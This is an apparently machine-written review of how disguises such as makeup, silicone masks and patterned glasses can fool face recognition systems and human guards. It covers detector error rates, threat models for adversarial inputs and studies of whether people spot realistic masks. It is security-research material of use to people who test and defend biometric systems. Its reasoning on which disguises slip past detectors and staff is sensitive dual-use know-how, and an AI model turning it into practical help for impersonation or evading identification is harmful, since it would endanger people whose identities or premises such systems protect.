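# Disguises that look real: non-suspicious inputs and physical impersonation of face recognition systems

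## How a face recognition system decides, and where a disguise enters

A face recognition system compares a camera image of a face with one or more stored images and reports whether they show the same person. Researchers have studied the problem since the 1960s. *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* (Hernandez-Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues, 2021) lists border control, surveillance, phone unlocking, forensic work and online shopping among the current uses of face recognition. A camera can record a face at a distance and without the person's help, which makes faces convenient for these uses but also easy to copy.

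Changing what is in front of the camera can be enough to make a face recognition system give a wrong answer, without breaking into its software. A passer-by may notice nothing odd about the change, which could be makeup that follows another person's features, a close-fitting silicone mask or a pair of glasses. Such disguises are used for impersonation, where the wearer wants the system to recognise a different person (either someone in particular or anyone whose face it has on file), or for concealment, where the wearer wants not to be recognised. Machine-learning papers call concealment dodging, NIST (the US National Institute of Standards and Technology) calls it evasion, and *On the Robustness of Face Recognition Algorithms Against Attacks and Bias* (Singh, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) calls it obfuscation.

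A disguise worn to fool a face recognition system is a presentation attack, in which someone shows the camera something meant to make the system err. The term comes from the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, whose current edition is *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023). The term covers printed photographs, replayed videos and worn disguises, but not attacks that happen behind the camera, such as tampering with the stored images.

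### From the camera to a yes or no

Detection software finds the face in a camera frame, along with a few landmarks such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth. The software then aligns the face by rotating, scaling and cropping the image until the landmarks sit at fixed positions, so that tilted and upright heads end up in the same position. A neural network turns the aligned image into an embedding, a list of numbers (128 and 512 are common lengths). Engineers don't assign these numbers meanings such as the width of the nose. They train the network on many photographs of many people until it produces similar lists for two images of the same person and dissimilar lists for images of two different people.

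From here on the system works with the lists alone. A usual measure of how alike two embeddings u and v are is the cosine of the angle between them:

s(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system treats the two faces as the same person. In an example with invented numbers, a phone has a threshold of 0.40. Its owner, photographed on another day in worse light, scores 0.71 against the stored image, and a stranger scores 0.06. The same stranger in makeup that imitates the owner scores 0.43, and the phone unlocks. The calculation does not check for makeup. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues observe that designers build recognition systems to tell users apart, and that checking whether the face at the sensor is genuine is a separate task.

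Whoever runs the system chooses the threshold, usually by looking at the false match rate, which is the share of comparisons between different, undisguised people that the system wrongly accepts. Operators can choose a very low rate. NIST, which tests commercial algorithms, has scored one-to-one comparison at a false match rate of 0.000001, or one wrong acceptance in a million comparisons, according to Biometric Update's *deep glint and visionlabs lead latest nist biometric facial verification report*. The rate covers only strangers who show their own faces and make no effort to pass as someone else, so a low rate does not limit how often an impostor can succeed with a disguise designed to raise the score.

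### One claimed identity, or a list of them

In verification, the person claims an identity and the system makes one comparison to check it. A phone compares the user's face with its owner's, and a passport gate compares the traveller's face with the passport photograph. To unlock a stolen phone, a thief has to impersonate its owner, and hiding his own identity is not enough. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) gives the example of impersonating someone to gain fraudulent access to a bank account.

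There are exceptions. ISO/IEC mention a person whom someone else compels to unlock a device and who would rather have it refuse.

In a search, the person doesn't claim an identity, and the system compares the face with everyone on a list. The attacker's goal depends on who is on the list. At an office door that opens for any employee, the list holds the people allowed in, and an intruder needs to resemble any one of them. A longer list makes this easier. If a single comparison has a false match rate of f and the list holds N people, an undisguised stranger matches at least one entry with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N, provided the comparisons are independent. For example, if f is one in a million and the list holds 10,000 employees, the probability is about 1%.

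By contrast, a gambler banned from a casino wants its face search to return no name, so he benefits from concealing his identity. To measure how often a system misses undisguised people, NIST searches for people who are on the list and counts the searches in which the correct entry scores below the threshold.

Hiding the face altogether is a poor way to exploit that error. The standard's fuller text, *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (2024), available through the Czech online standards database Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh, notes that when the software can extract nothing from a face, the result may be another capture attempt or a special procedure, neither of which the attacker wants. A concealer does better with something that passes for an ordinary face and resembles nobody on the list. Resembling the wrong person is also risky, because on some systems any returned name starts an investigation.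 Some systems return the closest candidate whatever its score, so a concealer has to change more to drop out of their results.

One person may pursue both aims at once. A banned traveller using someone else's passport at a border gate needs to match its photograph and also wants to avoid being matched to the watch list.

### The detector beside the comparison

The comparison cannot distinguish a disguise from a face, so many systems add presentation attack detection, a component that decides whether the face shown is genuine and undisguised. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues describe two ways to include it. In a serial arrangement, the detector runs first, and only faces that pass go on to the comparison. In a parallel arrangement, both components process the image at the same time, and the system merges their scores into one decision. The serial arrangement avoids unnecessary comparisons,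 but each attempt takes longer than in the parallel one.

An impersonator therefore has to get past both the detector and the comparison when they run in series. When the system merges their scores, whether he must satisfy both depends on the merging rule. If the designer adds the two scores, for example, a very close resemblance may compensate for a face that looks slightly artificial. ISO/IEC distinguish the impersonator's task from that of a concealer, who also wants to pass the detector but wants the comparison to fail.

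Not every system has a detector. A border checkpoint that an officer watches constantly may do without one, but a cash machine that relies on biometrics alone is more likely to need one, according to the fuller text from Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh.

Four error rates describe how well a face recognition system works. The false match rate and the false-alarm rate concern people who are not trying to deceive anyone, and the other two concern attackers.

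| Rate | What testers present | What they count as an error | Name in the 2023 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| False match rate | Pairs of different, undisguised people | The comparison accepts the pair | Same term, with no definition of its own in this standard |
| Attack match rate | Impersonation attempts | The comparison accepts the attempt | None; the nearest is IAPAR |
| Missed-attack rate | Attacks of one kind | The detector passes the attack as genuine | APCER |
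| False-alarm rate | Genuine presentations | The detector calls the presentation an attack | BPCER |

Much of the literature abbreviates the attack match rate as IAPMR. The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* has no entry under that name. It has IAPAR, the impostor attack presentation accept rate, which counts the attempts that get past the whole system, including the detector. A system with a good detector can have a high attack match rate and a low IAPAR, so it matters which of the two a paper means. The edition also matters, because ISO and IEC withdrew the 2017 edition on 10 January 2023 and list the second edition as published.

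The detector's two rates are simple proportions. Write R = 1 when the detector calls a presentation an attack and R = 0 when it calls it genuine. Over N attacks of one kind and M genuine presentations,

missed-attack rate = 1 − (R₁ + … + R_N) / N

false-alarm rate = (R₁ + … + R_M) / M

A stricter detector misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, so either error rate means little without the other. A tester can fix one rate and report the other, for instance the false-alarm rate at the setting where the detector misses 5% of attacks. The standard does not allow testers to average the two rates into a single score.

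The comparison has a similar trade-off, which the text from Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh illustrates with two settings. At a very strict threshold, the system accepts 0% of attacks but turns away 65% of genuine users. At a sensible threshold, it turns away only 1% of genuine users but accepts 41% of attacks. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they show why a claim that no disguise got through proves little on its own. Under the 2023 edition, testers should report the sum of the two rates, 65% in the first case and 42% in the second, so that the result also reflects how many genuine users were turned away.

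Testers must also compute missed-attack rates separately for each kind of attack. ISO/IEC gives a hypothetical example in which two detectors face ten kinds of attack, each presented equally often. The first detector catches 90% of all attacks, but misses every attack of the tenth kind, while the second catches 85% of each kind. Although the first has the better overall rate, an attacker who finds out about the tenth kind can get past it every time.

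### A worked example of the two stages

Suppose that people in disguise make 1,000 attempts to impersonate someone. The numbers are invented. The comparison, left to itself, accepts 700 of them, an attack match rate of 70%. The detector misses 10% of the attempts. If the two errors are independent, it misses the same 10% among the 700 that match, and 70 attempts succeed:

0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07

So 7% get through. In the language of the standard, 7% is the IAPAR.

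The independence assumption is doubtful because both components process the same face. Without it, the share of attempts that gets through is the missed-attack rate multiplied by the attack match rate among the missed attempts, and that match rate can be anywhere from 0 to 1. For the detector that fails completely on one kind of disguise in ten, 10% of all attempts succeed if every attempt with that kind matches the target, and none succeed if no attempt with that kind does. In both cases, the overall attack match rate is still 70% and the missed-attack rate is still 10%.

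The true figure could plausibly be higher or lower than 7%. A skilled mask-maker may produce a mask that has the target's proportions and also looks like skin. The attempts that fool the comparison would then be disproportionately those that fool the detector, and the true figure would be above 7%. Makeup could push it below 7%, because a light application looks genuine but may leave the wearer too unlike the target, while a heavy one increases the resemblance but is easier to detect. Only a test that runs both components on the same attempts can show which effect dominates for a given disguise.

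The calculation also assumes a fixed set of attempts, which fits a laboratory test better than a real attack. An attacker who can test several disguises at home will use the one that worked. Repeated attempts raise the chance of success too, and five independent attempts at 7% each give a 30% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.93⁵). However, five attempts in the same mask are hardly independent, and a system may lock after the third.

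### Disguises among other presentation attacks

Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues sort the common attacks by what the attacker holds up or puts on. In a photo attack, the attacker shows the camera a picture of the target, either printed or on a screen. In a video attack, the attacker replays a recording, which adds blinking and moving lips. A mask attack reproduces the shape of the face in three dimensions. A remaining group includes makeup, plastic surgery and deepfakes, which are videos in which software has swapped one person's face for another's.

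A worn disguise is meant to fool people nearby as well as the camera. A printed photograph or a screen only has to fool the camera, and anyone standing nearby would see a person holding it up to the lens. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues remark that most systems without a detector fall for attacks that an ordinary person would spot easily. This hardly matters when nobody is watching, as in the remote enrolment and login that Ngan and colleagues point to, where no trusted attendant supervises the capture and an attacker can present a face altered in any way he likes.

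According to the text from Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh, staff often watch people enrol, which gives them a chance to notice an artefact; they are less likely to be present at verification, and when they oversee a search they tend to look less closely than at enrolment. At a staffed gate, the attacker has to get past a human as well as the detector and the comparison, and so needs what researchers call a non-suspicious input, one that a human would take for a real face.

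A worn disguise also poses a different problem for detectors, many of which look for signs that a living person is present. A person in makeup has real skin and real movements. According to the standard, a detector built to recognise artificial features is unlikely to work on altered natural ones, and makeup is a significant challenge. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues, by contrast, say that texture and colour make makeup attacks easier to detect than surgery or deepfakes. Neither text gives an error rate for makeup to support its judgement. The two may also refer to different kinds of makeup, since the evidence available to a detector differs greatly between a few strokes around the eyes and a full imitation of another face.

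## The attacker's options: any face that looks real to a person

Machine-learning researchers first studied a much narrower kind of deception than disguise. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and co-workers showed that an image classifier could mislabel a photograph after a change too slight for a person to see, and they called the altered images adversarial examples. Many papers on defences followed, much of that work motivated by security. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues objected that well over fifty of these papers studied an abstract game that matched no particular threat. They preferred to define an adversarial example more widely, as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Under that definition, someone wearing a silicone mask at a passport gate also presents an adversarial example.

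### Five action spaces

A wide definition needs to describe what an attacker can do. Gilmer and colleagues call this the action space, the set of inputs an attacker is allowed and able to present. They distinguish five cases, based on whether the attacker chooses the starting example or is given one, and on what a human must still see in the result.

| Action space | What the attacker may present | Face example |
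|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image with changes that no human can detect | Someone alters the pixels of a passport photo, and the result looks identical to the original |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image with any changes that keep its content | A harasser crops and recolours a compromising photo to get it past a filter, and the victim must stay recognisable |
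| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a human would take for a real input | An intruder passes a guard in a mask that looks like an ordinary face |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required content | A user wants to post a face, anyone's, on a site whose software blocks faces |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | A thief holds whatever he likes up to a stolen phone |

The harasser, the guarded entrance and the stolen phone come from the paper. The other two examples are invented, and the paper has no convincing example for the first row. It reports a search for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make an undetectable change, which found none. An attacker may prefer a subtle change, but if none works he can make an obvious one or start from a different picture.

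The five cannot be ranked from strict to loose. A cartoon of a face contains a face but would not fool a guard, while an ordinary-looking stranger satisfies the guard without carrying any particular content. Some attacks have to meet both requirements. For example, at a border gate where an officer compares the traveller with the passport photograph, a disguise has to look real and resemble the person in the photograph.

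Gilmer and colleagues separate the limits of tools and materials from the limits an observer imposes. For example, a mask can widen a nose but cannot shrink a skull, even when no one is watching.

### From altered pixels to a choice of face

In the standard version of the problem, the attacker receives an image x with the correct label y and looks for the most harmful small change δ:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ < ε

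L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, for example the largest change to any one pixel, and ε is the maximum size allowed. A tester then reports how often the model errs on images altered in this way.

Gilmer and colleagues describe the disguise case in words only. The notation below is a reconstruction of their description and does not appear in the paper. The attacker chooses a person p and a disguise d such that

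s(u(p, d), v) > τ and H(p, d) = 1

Here u(p, d) is the embedding of the camera's image of p wearing disguise d, v is the target's stored embedding, s is the similarity between the two, and τ is the threshold. H equals 1 when a human who sees p in the disguise thinks the face is real. If the attacker can match anyone on a list, the highest score must exceed τ. For concealment, the highest score must be at or below τ.

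The reconstruction contains no x, so there is no change to measure and no ε to limit it. The attacker also doesn't need to maximise anything. He only has to pass the threshold, although some margin helps because light and angle alter the score from one capture to the next. And he can choose p, which the standard problem does not allow. Suppose that the threshold is 0.40, that two accomplices score 0.05 and 0.22 against the target with bare faces, and that makeup adds about 0.20 to either score. The second accomplice gets in and the first does not. (The numbers are invented, and real makeup would not add the same amount to every face.)

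Gilmer and colleagues argue that the standard form, with the bare face as x and the makeup as δ, only makes sense if the defender sees the face before the disguise goes on. A guard who has never met the intruder cannot compare the two. Against that guard, makeup that transforms the whole face works as well as makeup that reshapes the eyebrows, provided both results look like a real person's face. A limit ε on the size of δ would rule out the first for no reason. The size of the change does matter when the defender knows the bare face, because a receptionist who greets an employee every morning, for example, will notice if his nose looks different.

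### A human judge, or any defender

Under the paper's general definition, a human judges whether an input is non-suspicious. Its mask example instead requires that "the defender cannot detect that they are wearing a mask". The two conditions agree if the defender is a guard, but differ when the defender also has presentation attack detection. If a guard takes a silicone mask for a real face but an infrared camera exposes it, the mask is non-suspicious under the definition but fails the example's condition.

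The stolen phone example in Gilmer and colleagues' paper suggests that a person judges whether an input is suspicious. The phone, an iPhone X, measures depth as well as appearance, so it can reject a flat photograph. If "the defender" included such hardware, the thief would be restricted in what he could present, yet the paper classes the case as one of unconstrained inputs. On this reading, a detector is part of the system the attacker has to beat and does not change which disguises count as non-suspicious.

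In *SoK*, a survey of what attackers know about the systems they attack, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) instead describe each of the five cases by a "human-like distinguisher". This is a function D that should output 1 for an adversarial input and 0 for an ordinary one. D may have the abilities of a person or of any real-world system that people have built, such as an infrared detector.

The success rate depends on who or what determines whether a mask is suspicious. Suppose 100 masks fool the guards, a detector catches 60 of them, and the remaining 40 all match their targets. If only human judgment counts, all 100 masks are non-suspicious and 40 succeed, a rate of 40%. If the detector's results also count, only 40 masks are non-suspicious and all of them succeed, a rate of 100%. The human standard is more useful for disguises because it separates how often people accept a mask from how often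 machines do.

Neither version specifies who is looking at the face or for how long. Gilmer and colleagues point out that whether people detect an altered image depends on how much time they have and whether they have a motive to look for differences. A guard with a queue waiting and an examiner who expects a mask could disagree about whether the same face is real.

### Guards, lists and a stolen phone

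In the paper's most detailed face example, an operator has banned a group of people from an area. The operator's database holds all their faces, and cameras throughout the area search for them. Guards patrol the area and watch the entrances. They don't know the banned people by sight, but they make sure everyone who enters has a visible face, and they look out for suspicious behaviour. The group succeeds if any one member gets in. It may choose any member and any disguise, as long as the result looks like a real person with a mostly uncovered face. A scarf over the nose is not allowed, but the disguised face need not resemble anyone in particular.

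If the database instead lists the people whom the system should admit, an intruder has to pass for one of them, as Goodfellow (2018) points out in the written lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. With a false match rate of one in a million and 1,000 people on the list, a stranger's face matches nobody about 99.9% of the time. Almost any new face will therefore work for a banned person who can stop resembling his own photograph, while an impersonator needs one of the 0.1% that match someone on the list.

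Without guards, the same door is an unconstrained case, because an intruder can hold up a print, a tablet or a pattern that no person would call a face. The stolen phone is also unconstrained, but the thief has to be recognized as one particular person, the owner. The thief also has to build a physical object that passes the phone's depth measurement. Gilmer and colleagues cite a report of hackers who said they had done so.

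A person may still judge the image even if nobody is watching the camera. In another of the paper's examples, a driver alters a licence plate so that traffic cameras misread it, and a reading error may send the photograph to a human reviewer. Similarly, a bank that lets customers enrol from home could have staff check the pictures later. An attacker would then need a non-suspicious input, but it would only have to look real in a still image.

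### Would an attacker prefer a mask to glasses?

Some of the best-known attacks on face recognition use glasses with a printed pattern that makes the software mistake the wearer for someone else. Gilmer and colleagues argue that an impersonator at a staffed checkpoint would prefer a high-quality prosthetic that also fools the guard. The guard might also have instructions to compare each person with the picture the system returns, because the software is known to make mistakes. An intruder wearing the glasses would fail that comparison if he looked nothing like the employee in the picture.

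They apply the same reasoning to road signs. Researchers have computed stickers that make a car's software misread a stop sign, but this takes effort and expertise, and the stickers may not work on the software in a real car. An attacker can knock the sign over with little effort and no expertise, and this works every time.

A guard can compare a person with the returned picture only when that person is impersonating someone else. When the system fails to recognise a banned person, it returns no picture to check. The objection is therefore much weaker for glasses that a banned person wears to avoid recognition.

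An impersonator might choose printed glasses over a mask because they cost less. The frames need little material, whereas a good mask of a chosen person takes skilled work and detailed knowledge of that person's face. Some masks are cheap, though. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) mentions a 3D-printed prosthetic of the artist Leo Selvaggio's face on sale for $200. It would help a buyer who wants to avoid recognition, but not one who needs to look like a particular employee. The glasses also require someone to compute the pattern, with access to the target software or to a similar model that can stand in for it.

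A better reply is that glasses give the attacker deniability. If a guard stops a man in glasses, he can blame the software for the mistake, which a man disguised as a colleague cannot do. Gilmer and colleagues grant that less noticeable attacks may offer better deniability and may work for longer before being discovered. But the excuse depends on the glasses looking ordinary, and according to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022), later researchers judged the first adversarial frames conspicuous.

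Operators can also prevent attacks that use glasses by having people take them off. Vice's *AI-Fooling Glasses Could Be Good Enough to Trick Facial Recognition at Airports* reports that the researchers behind the glasses asked the US Transportation Security Administration to consider having people remove glasses, hats and jewellery before a face scan. A rule against masks is harder to enforce, since an officer has to notice the mask first.

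The objection is convincing for a door where a guard sees the matching photograph. It is weaker where guards only watch for odd behaviour, and it does not apply where nobody is watching.

### Trying bare faces

An attacker may not need a disguise. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, he alters nothing and hopes that the system will make an error. The name refers to the test set, the examples that developers keep out of training to measure a model's error rate. If that rate is above zero, some unaltered input already fools the system. Gilmer and colleagues found that many published defences against small changes made more errors on unaltered images than the undefended model did, so this attack was more likely to beat them.

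The false match rate gives a rough idea of how the attack would fare at a door. Suppose that 10 people try their own faces against a list of 1,000 employees. That makes 10,000 comparisons, as many as when one stranger faces a list of 10,000. If errors are independent, the same formula gives the chance of at least one false match at a false match rate f:

- f = 1 in 10,000: 1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%
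- f = 1 in 1,000,000: 1 − 0.999999^10,000 ≈ 1%

Independence is a strong assumption. If a few faces account for most of the errors because they resemble many people on the list, the formula overstates the chance that a random group of ten includes someone who succeeds. Attackers who recruit someone because he looks like an employee will do better than a random group.

The banned group benefits when the system fails to recognise somebody on the list. If a search misses 2% of undisguised people (an invented figure) and ten members each try once, there is an 18% chance that at least one gets through, since 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18. But every failed attempt may bring a guard, so trial and error is risky.

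Goodfellow notes in his lecture that an attacker who finds one input that causes a mistake can use it again in every later interaction. A group that finds one face that opens the door can probably use it the next day too, so the 63% is better read as the chance of finding a way to get in repeatedly, rather than just once.

Goodfellow also co-wrote the 2018 paper, but in a subsection under his name he disagrees with the weight it gives to ordinary errors. He argues that for security it also matters whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it and use it against other models. Errors that are very rare among ordinary inputs may still be easy to construct. He would choose between models by estimating how often they will be attacked. In his lecture, he compares two image classifiers, one undefended and the other resistant to small changes but less accurate on normal pictures. The resistant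 one is the better choice only if attacks make up at least about 7.1% of its inputs.

His argument applies well to disguises. The false match rate almost directly measures how well the test set attack works, but two systems with the same false match rate may have very different attack match rates.

### Who moves first

A defender's prospects also depend on who moves first. If the attackers must first commit to a fixed method of making masks, their masks will fall within a recognisable range, and the defender can collect samples and train a detector on them. Goodfellow says that the defender usually wins when the attacker moves first. His example is the text CAPTCHA, the distorted letters that websites use to keep software out. The website is in the attacker's position because it is trying to fool a machine, and it has to show its letters first. Software has been able to read them since 2013.

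The other order is much harder for the defender, who has to choose a system before the attackers design something to beat it. Goodfellow calls this the main reason the problem remains unsolved. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke many published methods for detecting altered images. Some of those methods might have been adequate against existing attacks, but their designers had often not said which order they assumed.

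An operator may install a face recognition gate and leave it in place for years. A mask-maker who can buy the same model, or try masks at the gate itself, can then adapt the masks to it. A laboratory that trains a detector on silicone masks and tests it on more silicone masks is measuring an easier task, because the detector was trained after the attacker's kind of mask was known. Testing on an unfamiliar kind of mask comes closer to the harder task the gate faces. Even then, the masks have usually not been designed to defeat that particular detector, so the result may still overstate how well it works.

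### Measuring what looks real

Nobody knows how to compute H, the human verdict in the reconstructed notation. The size of a change in pixels is a poor substitute. For example, Gilmer and colleagues note that viewers hardly notice when an image shifts sideways by one pixel, although the shift changes most pixel values considerably. The best automatic measures of visual similarity rely on neural networks, the same kind of system whose weaknesses the tester wants to measure. Similarity is also the wrong quantity for a disguise, because the guard has no original to compare it with.

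Gilmer and colleagues call for proxy metrics, measurable stand-ins for human judgement. For content-preserving changes, they suggest defining families of acceptable alterations, training without one or more of them, and testing on the ones left out. They offer no general proxy for non-suspicious inputs because they think these depend too much on the setting. They recommend solving concrete threats first.

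Researchers who attack face recognition have used narrower criteria than whether a face looks real to a person. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) lists two attacks, one using a hat and the other a face mask, as using total variation to limit how noticeable they are. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so a low value means a smooth pattern, but such a pattern on a hat can still look very strange. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018) instead trains a network to generate patterns for eyeglasses. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, explains that this network learns from real eyeglasses because inconspicuousness is hard to model mathematically. The method can produce frames that resemble real ones, but this doesn't show that a guard would find nothing odd about the wearer.

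The alternative is to have people judge the images. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which software has to tell birds from bicycles and attackers may submit any picture. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) mentions new photographs, 3D renderings, composites and the output of image generators. Attackers have far more options here than in the standard problem. Brown, Carlini and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 10^4494 possible images lies within the usual distance of any picture in a standard test set.

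Under the proposed rules, at least three people judge each submitted picture, and it counts only if all of them answer "definitely". They give that answer only if they are confident that no other judge would say the opposite. The bird or bicycle has to be complete, unobstructed and real. Toys and paintings don't qualify, although photorealistic renderings do. The attacker wins if the software confidently gives the wrong answer. The software may abstain when in doubt, but it has to answer correctly on 80% of a set of ordinary pictures. The first defence to survive for 90 days wins the main prize.

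The organisers call these inputs unrestricted. Gilmer and colleagues would call them content-constrained, and excluding toys and paintings brings them close to non-suspicious inputs. Human judging was expensive, so the organisers planned to limit each team to ten attacks a day. They had also picked a question on which people rarely disagree. Judges would disagree much more often about whether a heavily made-up face looks real, so a unanimity rule would discard disguises that most guards would let through.

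The human-judged stage seems never to have started. The organisers first ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks and no judges. The scoreboard in the contest's code repository, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, shows a December 2019 entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato. It could abstain on a fifth of the images, and it scored 100% against all three attacks on the rest. The warm-up was easier for defenders because the attackers had moved first, and Brown and colleagues had expected uninteresting defences to win it. A status note from April 2020, preserved by Ecosyste.ms, announces that the full contest is in preparation. In December 2025, Good First Issue's listing of the repository, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, still gave September 2020 as the date of the last change.

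A later contest did use human judges. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) asked entrants to alter supplied photographs so that image classifiers mislabelled them. In the first two rounds, an automatic score combined the success rate with measures of how natural the pictures looked and how closely they resembled the originals. In the final, five people compared each successful picture with its original, voted on whether it still showed the same thing and graded its quality.

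Among the five leading teams, the one with the lowest automatic score in the first round (42.40) came second in the final, and the one with the highest (87.80) came fourth. The final used new pictures, so the human judges may not account for the whole reversal, but it is still a reason not to trust the automatic score alone. The organisers had included the resemblance measure to stop entrants from submitting pictures they had found online that already fooled classifiers, which effectively banned the test set attack. Entrants had to start from a given photograph, so the contest tested content-preserving changes, and its results apply less to a guard who meets a stranger in disguise.

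Researchers have since used the five action spaces mainly as a vocabulary. Fenaux and Kerschbaum, for example, write that work on adversarial examples concentrated on the two kinds of perturbation and has more recently extended to non-suspicious and content-constrained inputs. Other classifications sort attacks differently. *The Attack Generator* (2019) combines several earlier schemes under two main headings, the threat model and the attack strategy, and notes that the application determines which threats are realistic. The 2024 survey of face attacks sorts them by the object that carries the pattern, the attacker's aim and knowledge, and the method of computation.

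Fenaux and Kerschbaum also give the idea of passing for real a mathematical form. With D as the judge, human or machine, they compare how often it raises the alarm on adversarial and on ordinary inputs:

ζ = | Pr(D = 1 for an adversarial input) − Pr(D = 1 for an ordinary input) |

If D is a detector, the first probability is 1 minus the missed-attack rate, and the second is the false-alarm rate. Adversarial inputs are indistinguishable when ζ is 0. Fenaux and Kerschbaum regard this as an ideal and define a looser condition for practical use. Suppose one guard stops 30% of people in masks and 10% of people without, so ζ is 0.20. A second guard stops 30% of both groups. He catches the same share of masked people as the first guard, but his ζ is 0 because he cannot tell a mask from a face.

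## What people notice when they look at a disguised face

Researchers test whether a disguise looks real by showing it to people and asking them. Most of their evidence concerns silicone masks that cover the whole head and neck, with close-fitting holes for the wearer's own eyes, nostrils and mouth. Sanders, Ueda and colleagues (2017), in *Hyper-realistic face masks*, call such a mask realistic if people perceive it as a real face. This is a testable form of almost the same condition that Gilmer and colleagues set for a non-suspicious input.

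People can fail to notice that a face is disguised, and they can wrongly match a disguised face to a photograph of someone else. A guard who only watches a door can make the first mistake, while a passport officer can make both.

### Masks in photographs and on a bench

Sanders and colleagues first showed 60 people at the University of York 20 photographs, one at a time, 19 of real faces and one of a man in a mask. Participants estimated each person's age and rated each face for trustworthiness, dominance and attractiveness, with no time limit. When the experimenters asked afterwards what they had thought of the faces and whether they had noticed anything unusual, nobody used the word "mask". The experimenters then said that half of the participants had seen a mask, and asked each person to guess whether they were in that half. Only 22% guessed that they were, although everyone had seen one.

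Finally, the participants learned that there had been a mask and looked for it among all 20 pictures. This time 70% found it, but 78% picked out at least one real face as well. Sixty people in Kyoto took the same test with the same Western faces. Again nobody mentioned a mask, and fewer than half found it at the end.

In the live version, a man sat on a bench in a university courtyard in York or Kyoto, wearing a silicone mask, an obvious party mask or no mask. Experimenters stopped 407 passers-by about 5 or 20 metres from him. The passers-by rated the man on the same three scales, then turned away from him and answered questions from memory. Of the 160 who saw a silicone mask, two mentioned it when asked what they thought of him, and three more did when asked whether anything was unusual. All five had stood about 5 metres away.

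These numbers make the silicone masks look more convincing than they were. Even when the man wore a party mask, only 49% of people at 5 metres and 42% at 20 metres mentioned it in their first answer, so many people leave out something they have plainly seen. A direct question gives a better idea of what they noticed. When the experimenters asked whether the man was wearing a mask, 43% of those who had seen a silicone mask said yes, compared with 97% for the party masks and 9% for the bare face, so some people had noticed something they did not volunteer. Both measures matter at a guarded door, because a guard who has doubts but doesn't voice them still lets the wearer in.

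### Two metres away at a passport desk

In *Hyper-realistic Face Masks in a Live Passport-Checking Task*, Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (2020) placed the mask wearer closer and gave people a reason to study his face. One evening at the London Science Museum, 54 visitors acted as passport officers. The traveller sat 2 metres away in a silicone mask. Each visitor compared him with a passport photograph and then answered three questions. They could see him throughout and look for as long as they liked.

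The first question was whether there was any other reason to refuse the traveller entry, and 13% of the visitors mentioned a mask. The second gave a list of possible concerns, including that he had disguised his appearance. Of the visitors who had not mentioned a mask, 11% now said he had. Before the third question, the visitors read that the traveller was a fraudster in a realistic mask half of the time. When asked whether he was wearing one at that moment, 10% said no.

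Twelve of the 54 visitors (22%) had noticed a disguise before anyone told them about masks. The true figure may be higher, because the paper also reports that 36% ticked "disguised appearance" on the list and does not reconcile this with the 11%. The answers to the third question are hard to interpret because the traveller wore the mask all evening. Some of the 90% who said yes may have been guessing, and nobody knows how many visitors would have said yes to his bare face after reading about the fraud.

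The visitors were better at comparing the face with the passport photograph. About half of them had a passport that showed a different man who looked similar to the mask, and only 8% of this group accepted the traveller as that man. That is about two of roughly 27 people, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 25%. Most would therefore have turned him away because his face didn't match the photograph, not because they had noticed the silicone. The mask was a stock model, and one made to resemble the passport holder might have fooled more of them.

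The other visitors had a passport that showed the traveller in the same mask, and 82% accepted it. This test is closer to a fraud in which someone has already obtained a document with a masked photograph, so the officer has no mismatch to find.

### When people know there is a mask

Some people in the live tests may have kept quiet because it is awkward to call a stranger's face fake. *More human than human* (Sanders, Ueda and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem by showing 120 people in York and Kyoto pairs of photographs on a screen, one of a mask and one of a real face, and asking which was the mask. Guessing would give the right answer 50% of the time. When the pairs appeared for half a second, people answered correctly for 66% of the silicone masks and 98% of the party masks.

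Another 120 people had no time limit. They took about two seconds on each pair with a silicone mask and got 81% right, so they still mistook the real face for the mask in about one pair in five. The test was also easier than a guard's job, because the participants knew that every pair contained a mask, and if they were sure about one picture they could work out the other.

Fitzpatrick, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks*, showed 30 people one photograph at a time for a quarter of a second. They scored the answers with a standard measure of how well someone tells two things apart:

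d′ = z(share of masks called masks) − z(share of real faces called masks)

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means the viewer cannot tell masks from real faces. The average d′ was 4.01 for Halloween masks and 1.29 for silicone masks. A viewer who labels 74% of masks and 26% of real faces as masks would score about 1.29.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues also doubled the size of the pictures twice, and a preliminary analysis found no difference. This is consistent with the advantage of standing closer to a live wearer, because enlarging a photograph adds no detail. Although the paper is recent, the team collected these data in 2017 and 2018, so we can learn little from them about how newer masks would fare.

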